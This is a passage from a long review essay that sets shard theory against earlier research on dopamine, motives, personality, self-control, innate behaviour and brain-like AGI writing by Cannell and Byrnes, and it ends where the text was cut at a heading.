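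Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine activity that seems not to depend on reward at all. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right depending on whether most were high or low. In the tail (rear end) of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to this response. It shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced one of the familiar sounds.

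This pattern fits an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes right after high tones 60 per cent of the time, going right produces an error of 0.4. At 95 per cent, the error is 0.05. This error is the bracketed term in Williams's formula, without the reward. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in this region as the mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. Stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect of this kind.

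An animal cannot learn which action brings reward through repetition alone, and in the simulations the action signal supported reward-guided learning only alongside an ordinary reward prediction error. Reward may therefore start a habit that repetition then stabilises. This would help to explain why the rats in Bouton's laboratory formed habits once the food had become predictable, since strengthening through repetition doesn't require a surprising reward. It doesn't explain why unpredictable food kept other rats goal-directed. For shard theory, this role for repetition means that the strength of an influence on behaviour may not depend only on past reward.

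Another result bearing on the context claim comes from Gershman and Lak (2024), who measured how closely animals' choices depended on the situation in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*. When choices depended more closely on the situation, the dopamine response to reward was smaller and the animals' behaviour changed less in response. Finely tailored habits may use much of a brain's limited capacity, which would favour influences that apply across many situations.

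Dopamine may also help build the world model. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats while they learned to predict cues that had no connection with reward, a modern counterpart of Tolman's latent learning. Dopamine tracked errors in these predictions and, later, errors in predicting reward. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, had already reviewed evidence that animals learn more from such errors than how much reward a cue predicts. A 2026 review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describes general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about what information they contain. If dopamine contributes both to learning about the world and to forming values, the brain may not separate the two processes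 as neatly as the juice story does.

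## Research on motives, personality and self-control

Dopamine researchers usually follow an animal for days or weeks, but shard theory also has to explain why people keep some interests for decades and why someone who is patient with strangers can be short-tempered at home. Psychologists and economists were studying both questions, as well as failures of self-control, long before shard theory appeared in 2022.

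### Motives that outlive their rewards

The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who picks a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour may end up absorbed in it for life. Allport rejected the leading theories of motivation of the 1930s, which traced every adult interest back to a few inborn drives. William McDougall derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct, and psychoanalysts traced a great many interests to sex.

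Some of Allport's evidence came from animals. In one experiment, Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. He applied it again four days later. A month after the start, he found no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than untreated rats.

The sailor resembles Pope and Turner's baby, who gets her reward from sugar but comes to want juice. Both come to want something other than the reward that created the motive. Allport therefore anticipated much of the world-model claim and part of the reward claim. He credited Robert Woodworth with a similar idea from 1918.

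But Allport also claimed that a motive can last after its original reward has gone, whereas the baby in shard theory's example still finds juice rewarding. Whether a shard would last without reward depends on the learning rule. Under Williams's rule without a baseline, an unrewarded action changes nothing, so an old motive would survive. With a positive baseline, every unrewarded attempt would weaken it. Allport thought that a miser's thrift could even grow stronger over the years. Shard theory would probably need learned reinforcers to explain this, so that saving money becomes rewarding in itself.

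Allport had little sympathy for the idea that context activates motives. Behaviourists of the time explained lasting interests by chance associations. For example, someone who used to go fishing on sunny June days might feel like fishing whenever the barometer or calendar at home reminded them of such a day. Shards become active in a similar way, but Allport thought this principle was trivial and left people's interests to accident. In his view, people's interests determine which stimuli they respond to. For instance, people who care about art notice and remember more of the art news in a paper.

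Critics usually object that Allport named a fact without giving a mechanism, and his article supports this objection. It lists conditioning, imitation, suggestion, trauma and several other processes as compatible with functional autonomy, but doesn't explain which of them makes a motive independent of its origin. In 1942 David McClelland suggested that such motives might just be slow to extinguish.

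McDougall had objected that if any practised activity can become a motive, walking and dressing should become stronger motives the better people get at them. Allport replied that only skills people are still learning can motivate them. A learner driver is eager to drive until driving becomes automatic, while a scientist stays motivated because there are always more problems to solve. This reasonably explains when a motive fades, but not how it forms. Credit assignment could explain that, though it accounts for a liking for juice better than for the sailor's craving for the sea, since his wages may have arrived weeks after the work.

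### Children at a summer camp

In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp that measured how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations. According to Mischel (2004), *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Newcomb was shocked that the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. Later researchers kept finding similar figures. Many of them treated the variation between situations as error and averaged it out. The averages show that some people are more sociable than others overall, but Mischel suspected that part of the variation was characteristic of the person.

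Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this at another summer camp, which treated children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers watched the children, who were 7 to 13 years old, for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. Shoda, Mischel and Wright published the main results in 1994, and *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) built a theory on them.

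To decide what counted as a situation, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe other children, and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most important features were whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. On this basis, they chose five situations: another child teasing or provoking the child, another child approaching in a friendly way, and an adult giving praise, a warning or a time-out.

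For each situation, they measured how far a child's behaviour departed from the group average. This removed effects common to everyone, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and calculated the correlation between the two profiles. If the remaining variation had been noise, the average correlation would have been about zero.

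| Behaviour | Average correlation, all five situations | Average correlation, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Friendly, helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | Too rare after praise to calculate | 0.32 |

One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult warned him, but less so when another child approached him in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns "if-then" profiles. For example, if an adult warns the first child, then he becomes aggressive.

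Most of these correlations are modest, and they cover one summer in the lives of children who were at the camp because of their behaviour. Some of the stability in the children's behaviour may also have come from how other people treated them. If the counsellors always warned one child more harshly, that child could react more strongly every time without being unusually sensitive to warnings.

However, a study of 63 college students supports the same conclusion. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their profiles were fairly stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability.

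The camp study is better evidence for the context claim in people than a rat pressing a lever, but it supports a different part of the claim from Pope and Turner's own examples. They point out that most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would give the same amount of money to save a child far away. They attribute this to people having mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face. Nearly everyone shares that pattern, whereas the camp researchers removed shared patterns first and then found stable differences between children. Shard theory would predict such differences in children with different histories of reward, but nobody at the camp had recorded those histories.

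Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles with a network of units: ways of categorising events, expectations, feelings, goals and plans. Features of a situation activate some units, which then activate or inhibit others. Someone waiting for medical results may classify the situation as a threat and become anxious. The anxiety makes the person look for more signs of danger, which strengthen the sense of threat. The connections between units differ from person to person but stay much the same from one situation to the next.

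A situation in this model can also be a mood, a memory or something the person imagines. Pope and Turner define context in nearly the same way, as the information that reaches a circuit rather than the person's surroundings. In both theories, one person can have conflicting tendencies that are equally genuine. Mischel and Shoda give the example of a man who is very sensitive to rejection. He is violent when his partner pays attention to someone else and unusually tender when he is about to lose her.

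To check that such a network could produce stable profiles, they simulated 100 people in 15 situations. The average stability was 0.66, although they note that this figure depends on how much random variation they put in. Some simulated people also showed more of the behaviour overall, even though no unit represented a general tendency towards it. Similarly, a person with several narrow shards for helping particular people could appear to have a general trait of generosity.

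Mischel and Shoda's model therefore includes shard theory's context claim and a mechanism for activation, but it doesn't explain how reward would build the network. They attribute the connections to a person's learning history and temperament, but give no rule for which experiences strengthen which connections. The model also has no counterpart to shard theory's shared planner, since plans are one kind of unit among others in the network.

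### Interests that compete over time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie started from a different kind of inconsistency. People resolve to diet in the morning and give up in the evening, although they have learned nothing new about food. The standard economic model can't explain this because it assumes exponential discounting. Under that assumption, every extra hour of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so a person's preference between two rewards stays the same as both come closer.

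Ainslie argued in the 1970s that value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, which is called hyperbolic discounting. The usual formula, which James Mazur fitted to pigeons' choices in the 1980s, is:

> value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The constant k measures how impatient the learner is. Suppose a shopper values eating sweets at 50 and feeling well ten hours later at 100, and k is 0.2 per hour.

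| Time until the sweets | Value of the sweets | Value of feeling well later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| 5 hours | 25 | 25 |
| None | 50 | 33.3 |

The day before, she would rather feel well than have the sweets, but in the last five hours her preference reverses. If she knows this will happen, it makes sense for her to remove the temptation in advance.

Some pigeons can learn to block a temptation in advance. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave ten pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key, or a larger amount after a short wait if they didn't. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then lit a key of a different colour earlier in the trial. Pecking it prevented the tempting key from becoming available, and three of the pigeons did so consistently. They did not peck the early key when it had no effect on the later choice, so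 they weren't just pecking any lit key.

Ainslie developed this into a theory of the whole person in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001). In his theory, a person contains many interests, each a set of behaviours that a particular reward has selected. Interests with quick rewards win when those rewards are close, so interests with slower rewards have to act beforehand. One method is to make a rule that covers many choices at once. If the shopper decides only about today, the discounted value of the sweets is 50 and that of abstaining is 33.3. If she makes a single decision for the next nine days, the discounted values add up to 75.5 for the sweets and 76.3 for abstaining, so she abstains.

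Ainslie's theory anticipates the reinforcement claim and the competitive part of the bidding claim. It also includes a simple form of the self-protection claim, because one interest acts to keep a rival from taking over. But the pigeons were protecting a larger meal rather than a value. Unlike Turner's robot with its reward button, they probably needed no foresight, since ordinary reward could have taught them to peck the early key.

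The two theories disagree about reward. Ainslie's interests compete on the common measure of reward and last only as long as they keep earning it. Turner's shards usually don't predict reward.

Pope and Turner give their own example of a shopper, who avoids the sweets aisle. They argue that an agent maximising a single measure of sweets, free time and health would buy the sweets or not, but have no reason to avoid the aisle. They suggest that the sweets shard is most active when sweets are in sight, so shards capable of planning steer the shopper away from the aisle.

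Pope and Turner treat preferences about money similarly. Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a year away. They suggest that near opportunities activate different shards from distant ones. People's choices would then fit a hyperbola without anything in the brain calculating discounted values. Pope and Turner conceded that they had no satisfying explanation for this difference in activation.

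The shopper in the aisle fits their explanation better than the formula. With the numbers above, she would already prefer the sweets when she entered the shop and would not want to avoid the aisle. A much higher k and a much larger later benefit could move the reversal to the last minute, but the most obvious change in that minute is that she sees the sweets.

In a 1970 experiment, Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen told preschool children that they could have a snack they preferred if they waited, or a less attractive one at any time. The children waited about 11 minutes on average when both snacks were out of sight, but only about 1 minute when both were in view. The formula would not produce this difference, because it includes only amounts and delays.

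Another pigeon experiment favours Ainslie's account. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between a key that led to a choice of a smaller, earlier meal or a larger, later one, and a key that led only to the larger meal. The longer the pigeons had to wait after this first choice, the more they preferred the key that led only to the larger meal. The keys looked the same throughout, and only the timing changed. A shard theorist could count closeness in time as part of the context, but would still have to explain why preferences shift gradually with delay.

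One reader of Pope and Turner's essay suggested that promises are less reliable than immediate offers, and that people who grew up with dependable adults should be more willing to wait. Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin reported a similar effect in *Rational Snacking* (2013). Children waited about 12 minutes for a second marshmallow if an adult had just kept her promises to them, and about 3 minutes if she had broken them. Trust evidently matters, but because this change took only a few minutes, an updated expectation about the adult explains it more easily than a shard built up over years.

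Of the work covered here, Ainslie's comes closest to a full rival to shard theory. It describes both competing influences and a mechanism more exact than anything in the 2022 essays, but it does not describe an agent that comes to want things other than reward.

### Preferences made on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. One bet might have a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. Of 173 students, 127 asked for more money to sell the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

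If the students had relied on a stored preference, choosing and pricing should have ranked the options in the same order. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. People pay more attention to the amounts when they name a price, and give more weight to the chances when they choose.

The reversal is weak evidence for shards. Pope and Turner explain framing effects by saying that different framings activate different shards, and a shard theorist could say the same of these two questions. But the students presumably wanted money in both cases, so the reversal may come from two methods of calculation rather than two values.

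Researchers also disagree about the extent to which people construct their preferences when making decisions. In 2008 Itamar Simonson argued that people have inherent preferences as well, and *The Synthesis of Preference* calls for the study of both inherent and constructed preferences. Shard theory fits this compromise fairly well, because the shards persist between decisions but the balance among them depends on which are active at the time.

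In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) considers how to judge people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent. He does not assume that people have underlying "true preferences". He thinks it more likely that they combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgement only when they need one, for example to make a choice.

A reader of the 2022 essay wondered whether shard theory derived this view from first principles, quoting a passage in which the weight a person gives to each aspect can vary with the context. Turner agreed that both theories reject hidden utility functions and give context a large role, but he saw them as answers to different questions. Bernheim wants to identify the circumstances in which people choose with good information, and to infer their preferences from those choices. Shard theory aims to predict which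 circuits will form, given a brain's starting state and its reward circuitry. Turner therefore accepted the reader's other suggestion, made in private, that shard theory is a hypothesis about where context-dependent preferences come from.

The research on constructed preferences documents the phenomenon and includes a version of the context claim, but it doesn't explain how people came to care about the things they are weighing. Turner thanked the reader for the reference to Bernheim's article, which suggests that it was new to him. The article therefore anticipated shard theory but is not a documented source for it.

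## Twin studies and innate behaviour: testing the claim about the genome

To predict which circuits will form in a brain, we need to know what the brain starts with. According to shard theory, the genome specifies a fairly simple starting point. Many biologists and psychologists think people inherit much more, and they have evidence from twins, surgery and animal behaviour.

### The argument step by step

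Turner's example of the fear of death, from *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, breaks down into four steps:

1. Nobody is born with the concept of death. Children have to learn it.
2. The place where the concept forms in the brain, and the pattern of activity that represents it, differ from person to person.
3. A circuit that caused fear at every thought of death would need a connection to that place, but genes have to lay down the circuit before the concept exists.
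4. Genes therefore cannot attach fear directly to the thought of death. They can only supply rewards for simpler things, along with settings such as how fast a brain region learns.

Turner has no objection to an inborn circuit that detects a cute face from signals in the retina and releases reward, because the wiring of the senses is predictable. But he doubts that genes can build detectors for thoughts, such as the thought of cheating on a partner.

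### Counting bits

Nativists believe much of the mind is innate, while empiricists believe most of it comes from experience. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts Plato and Kant as nativists and Aristotle and Locke as empiricists. In the twentieth century, biologists had the same dispute about animals. Konrad Lorenz considered a newly hatched chick's pecking innate. In 1953 Daniel Lehrman objected that calling it innate did not explain how it develops, and cited research that traced it to the embryo's movements inside the egg. According to Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, biologists eventually agreed that behaviour develops through complex interactions between the organism, its genes and its experience. Blumberg, in *Development evolving*, still finds "instinct" an unsatisfactory description of abilities such as migration and maternal care.

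Turner cited Lehrman's argument in a note added in August 2022 as part of the reason he had become more confident. The argument offers limited support, because a chick that has practised its movements in the egg has still never got food by pecking.

The neuroscientist Zador compared the size of the genome with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying one target neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. By this calculation, the genome is too small by a factor of roughly half a million, while Zador gives a factor of a million or more.

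Zador concluded that genes must contain compressed rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules produce much innate behaviour. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A 2024 follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, models evolution and learning as two nested loops and suggests that a small genome favours simple, reusable circuit patterns.

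Jacob Cannell, who had described the brain as a universal learning machine in 2015, drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Cannell argued that most of the complexity in an adult's thinking must be learned because the genome is too small to encode it.

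The figures alone don't support either conclusion, because a short rule can generate a very large structure. They also have little to do with Turner's argument. At Zador's rate, a thousand connections from the concept of death to a fear circuit would take only 37,000 bits to specify. The genome has plenty of room for that, but it can specify those connections only if the concept's location is predictable.

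### How much of the cortex is learned

Supporters of a mostly learned cortex often cite experiments on ferrets from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eye, and many of its cells began responding to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In an experiment published in 2000, ferrets with this rewiring in one hemisphere learned to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, they usually went to the spout for light.

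The same piece of cortex can evidently learn to process sound or sight depending on its input. But the map of line angles in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, so the cortex was not completely flexible. In 2004 the laboratory reported that mice with similar rewiring learned to fear a light faster than normal mice. Mice usually learn to fear sounds faster than lights, and the sound pathway apparently kept this advantage when it carried signals from the eye. Genes that affect the wiring between brain regions can therefore influence what an animal readily learns to fear, even if the cortex learns its contents.

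One objection to Turner's second step is that a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replied that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, yet still care about others. He argued that a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains. But in 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces. Touching the faces activated nearly the same part of the cortex that responds to faces in sighted people.

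Steven Byrnes accepts this kind of regularity. Commenting on Miller's critique, he said that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate and that only the local connections start out random. He thought the concept of death might form in the same spot in most people, perhaps to within a millimetre, but not in the same neurons. This weakens Turner's third step, since an inborn connection to the right patch of cortex might give the genome some influence.

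Turner has become much less confident in the claim for a related reason. In 2022 he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 3 to 8 per cent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a method of training a neural network so that chosen data change only chosen parts of it. Genes might similarly steer learning towards particular regions of the brain, though he did not claim to know that they do.

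### Miller's evidence from twins

Miller called shard theory a relatively "blank slate" account and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it. This field measures heritability, the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with genetic differences. The classic method compares identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people:

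> heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose political views correlate at 0.4 between identical twins and at 0.2 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4. A shared upbringing would make both kinds of twin more alike, but in this example genes account for all the similarity. The other 60 per cent of the variation comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

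Miller put the heritability of both political values and the main personality traits at about 40 per cent. He also listed religious belief, moral intuitions, food preferences, vegetarianism, attitudes to investment and whether people vote as heritable values. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49 per cent, and shared upbringing usually had little effect.

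The twin method assumes that identical twins do not experience more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the method overestimates heritability. It underestimates the heritability of political views if parents chose each other for their politics, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variants. Studies that predict traits directly from DNA have similar problems. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* argues that environmental influences distort these predictions and that the biology behind them is mostly unknown.

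Even a perfect heritability estimate would not show how genes affect a value. Genes direct the growth of legs, but the number of legs a person has may have low heritability, because nearly everyone is born with two and accidents cause many of the exceptions. A fear of death that was fully innate and equally strong in everyone would have no heritability. Conversely, some heritable values must depend on genes indirectly, since Miller's own list includes voting, which is far too recent for people to have evolved a circuit for it.

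Turner had already made this point to a reader who raised twin studies in the comments on the main essay. He expected mathematical ability to be heritable but thought it unlikely that genes specify it directly, since our ancestors had little use for mathematics. Genes might instead adjust the learning settings in brain regions that usually end up handling mathematics, or how neurons there first connect. Turner compared this to the starting weights of an artificial neural network. These are random and contain no knowledge, but the right spread of values can make the network learn much better.

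Pope told Miller that he roughly guessed genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. In his view, shard theory describes the mechanisms through which genes act and rules out only extreme genetic determinism. This is a good defence against the twin studies, but it also means that they don't support shard theory, since the theory is compatible with almost any heritability.

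Miller also objected that evolution doesn't need to locate a concept in an adult brain. It only has to keep the genetic variants that happen to produce better behaviour, as it did with the spine and the retina. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, but asked what those variants do to the developing brain. One commenter contrasted the fear of death with the blink reflex, which babies have at birth and which a simple recipe for a circuit could produce. An abstract fear of dying appears much later and probably requires a lot of interaction with the world.

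Miller also thought shard theory implies that genes should matter less as people gain experience. He pointed out that the heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Byrnes was not surprised by this, because people who inherit different reward circuits may take years to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. For example, a child whose temperament would make authoritarian arguments appealing can't adopt them before hearing any.

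### Salt, pups and snakes

Animal experiments pose a harder problem because they can show a value changing before the animal has had a chance to learn the new one. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid into the cage with a distinctive sound. The lever was always followed by a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the lever appeared.

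The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salty water. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in a control lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

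Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula:

> attraction to a cue = learned value + logarithm of κ + discounted value of what follows

The factor κ (kappa) represents the effect of the animal's present state and equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned. If the learned value is −2, κ is 1 and the last term is 0, the rat avoids the lever. If lack of salt raises κ to 100, adding its natural logarithm, 4.6, brings the attraction to 2.6. As written, the formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed, so Robinson and Berridge add that the rat remembers which taste the lever predicts. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) simulates salt appetite using a reinforcement learner with a built-in drive that tracks how far the body is from its normal state.

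This is strong evidence against a simple version of the reinforcement claim, because the lever had never led to anything the rats liked. But in some earlier experiments, rats that had to perform an action to get salt did so no more often when they lacked it, unless they had already tasted salt in that state. This matches Balleine's experiment on hunger and unfamiliar food. Past experience of reward may therefore matter more for deliberate actions than for attraction to a cue.

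The experiment is less of a problem for the genome claim, because salt has its own taste receptors, with predictable wiring. Byrnes proposed an inborn circuit that gives reward when the body lacks salt and the cortex simulates a salty taste. Such a circuit would not need to locate the concept of a lever, but it would give genes some access to thoughts that include predictions about the senses.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who considered the genome claim confused, proposed a more general mechanism, in which the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from older brain circuits that already regulate the body's state. The thought of a dangerous person with a weapon would then activate an old fear circuit without any gene specifying where in the brain that thought is. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access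 to abstract concepts.

Maternal care raises a similar difficulty. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups and may even attack them, but she starts licking and retrieving her own pups soon after her first birth. Pregnancy hormones cause much of this change. A shard theorist could say that these hormones make the smell or touch of a pup rewarding and that the mother learns the rest, but she seems to have too little time to learn such complex behaviour. Experience can have a similar effect, though. In the 1960s Jay Rosenblatt found that rats that had never been pregnant began to care for pups after living with them for about a week.

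When a reader raised the salt experiment and maternal care, Turner conceded that hardwired mechanisms predict both better than shard theory does. He said the two examples count against a version of the theory that relies only on reinforcement and self-supervised learning, unless he had missed some of its implications.

Prepared fears are easier for shard theory to explain. In the 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found that laboratory-raised monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of toy snakes after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to them with fear. When the videos were edited so that the other monkeys seemed to fear flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. Genes might supply a rough detector for snake-like shapes that speeds up learning, which the genome claim allows. Some reactions need even less experience. Zador mentions that mice defend themselves against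 a looming shape and that rats avoid the smell of fox urine, both apparently innate responses to simple signals. But the monkeys' selective learning means that the same experience doesn't strengthen every association equally, so reward history alone would not predict what an animal comes to value or fear.

### How much of the argument was new

The general conclusion was at least 26 years old in 2022. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues argued that genes rarely specify innate representations, which would require them to specify detailed connections in the cortex, but often constrain the brain's architecture and the timing of its development. They supported this partly with simulations of neural networks. Their argument covers most of Turner's fourth step. Miller also pointed out that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had been discussing since the late 1980s how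 genes can omit information that a normal environment reliably supplies.

Turner doesn't appear to have drawn on either work. He told a reader that he disagreed with the nativist psychology he had read and had not yet read much evolutionary psychology. *Rethinking Innateness* is therefore best treated as an earlier work with similar ideas. The documented source is Byrnes's essay on social instincts, which asked how inborn drives could attach to learned concepts.

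Turner's main contribution was to compare the genome to a developer who can't predict where an AI will represent trees. If the same problem applies to genes, there are three possibilities: it has a genetic solution that developers could copy, it has one they can't copy, or it has none and most human values arise by other means. Turner favoured the third. The comparison put an old argument about innate ideas to a new use by treating human development as evidence about how to train an AI, but it added no new evidence that human values are inaccessible to genes.

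## Writing on brain-like AGI before shard theory

By 2022, LessWrong already had a small literature that used the human brain as a guide to future AI. Its writers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can, might work on some of the same principles as the brain. Two of them, Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, had between them published some version of nearly every claim in shard theory.

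### Cannell's universal learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) argued against the view that the mind is a collection of specialised programs written by evolution. In his account, the genome supplies learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and almost everything else comes from experience. He put the learned share of an adult mind at 99.999 per cent, without showing a calculation.

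Cannell's evidence included the rewired ferrets and blind people who navigate by echoes, partly using cortex that normally handles sight. Pope and Turner credit him in their main essay on a point about brain areas, so his post was a source for at least that point. One commenter objected that most people have the same functions in the same parts of the brain, and that damage to one region can cause a specific and lasting loss, such as being unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys the software it has learned to run, so such losses fit either view.

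His account of taste resembles the reinforcement claim. In it, infants start with a very simple sense of which tastes are good, and feedback from digestion and general wellbeing refines it until some adults like coffee and beer. He also anticipated the design claim, since he thought developers could best control an AI by controlling its training. He proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds that contained no computers, then moving the designs that behaved well to more realistic worlds.

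But Cannell's post conflicts with shard theory's claim about reward. He describes a universal learner as constantly improving itself with respect to a utility function, which he equates with the reward system, whereas Turner denies that reward is a utility function. Someone could therefore accept that the brain is mostly learned and still think that the learner pursues reward.

### Learning from scratch

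Byrnes holds a similar view of the cortex. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), he says a brain region learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more than random outputs would. He compares such a region to a memory system, which is useless at birth because it has no memories yet. The region can still have a lot of inborn structure, including its connections to other regions and a tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others.

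Byrnes applied this idea to the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, which, together with some smaller structures, make up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which would have to produce all of a newborn's useful behaviour. The brainstem has its own sensory and motor systems. In mice, it apparently contains a circuit that detects birds and makes the animal run.

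He called this a working assumption and admitted that he had not looked far into the evidence. It seemed less radical to him after he noted that the brain can hold about 10,000 times as much information as the genome, but that comparison has the same weakness as Zador's. In January 2023 he added a warning that the post contained important errors, mostly about which parts of the brain perform which steps.

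### How a thought gets a rating

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the learning subsystem, and the rest, which is largely inborn, the steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the learning subsystem could learn almost anything, and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn. Byrnes set out the full design in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, published in early 2022, but he had described most of its components earlier.

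His usual example, from *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), is a fear of spiders. With the later additions, it works like this:

1. A dark shape scuttles into view. An inborn circuit in the midbrain detects it, speeds up the heart and makes the person flinch.
2. The cortex also sees the spider. It has been building a world model by predicting its inputs, and it learns that spiders and this reaction go together.
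3. Learned predictors, which the series calls Thought Assessors, connect the concept of a spider to the bodily reaction. After that, just imagining a spider can make the heart race.
4. The steering subsystem combines the predictions with information about the state of the body and rates the thought.
5. A thought with a high rating persists and may lead to action, while one with a low rating gives way to another.

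The steering subsystem cannot detect what a person is thinking, so the predictors have to learn from events it can detect. When food enters the mouth, for example, inborn circuits signal that the person should already have been salivating. After enough meals, reading a menu makes the person salivate. In 2020 Byrnes thought the cortex received a reward for starting such reactions early. He withdrew this claim in June 2021. In his newer account, each predictor learns directly from a signal showing what it should have predicted.

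The ratings depend on the body's state, so they can change without any new learning. Suppose the predictors give a buffet 0.9 for food and 0.2 for company, and a walk with a friend 0.1 for food and 0.8 for company. If company has a weight of 1 and hunger gives food a weight of 2, the buffet scores 2.0 and the walk 1.0. If the person is too full and food has a weight of −1, the buffet scores −0.7 and the walk 0.7.

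*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) applied this idea to the salt experiment almost two years before Pope and Turner's main essay, so Byrnes's design could already explain the rats' sudden interest in the salt lever. Turner conceded that this behavior was a weak point for shard theory.

Byrnes also explained why reward should not train the whole brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he imagines a man called Ned whose brain changes every connection that contributed to a bad experience. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound and opens his eyes to see a huge spider. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is useful, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise such a shape as a spider. Perception therefore needs to learn from prediction errors rather than from reward. Pope and Turner assume the same division between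 predictive learning and reinforcement learning.

### How an agent comes to want something

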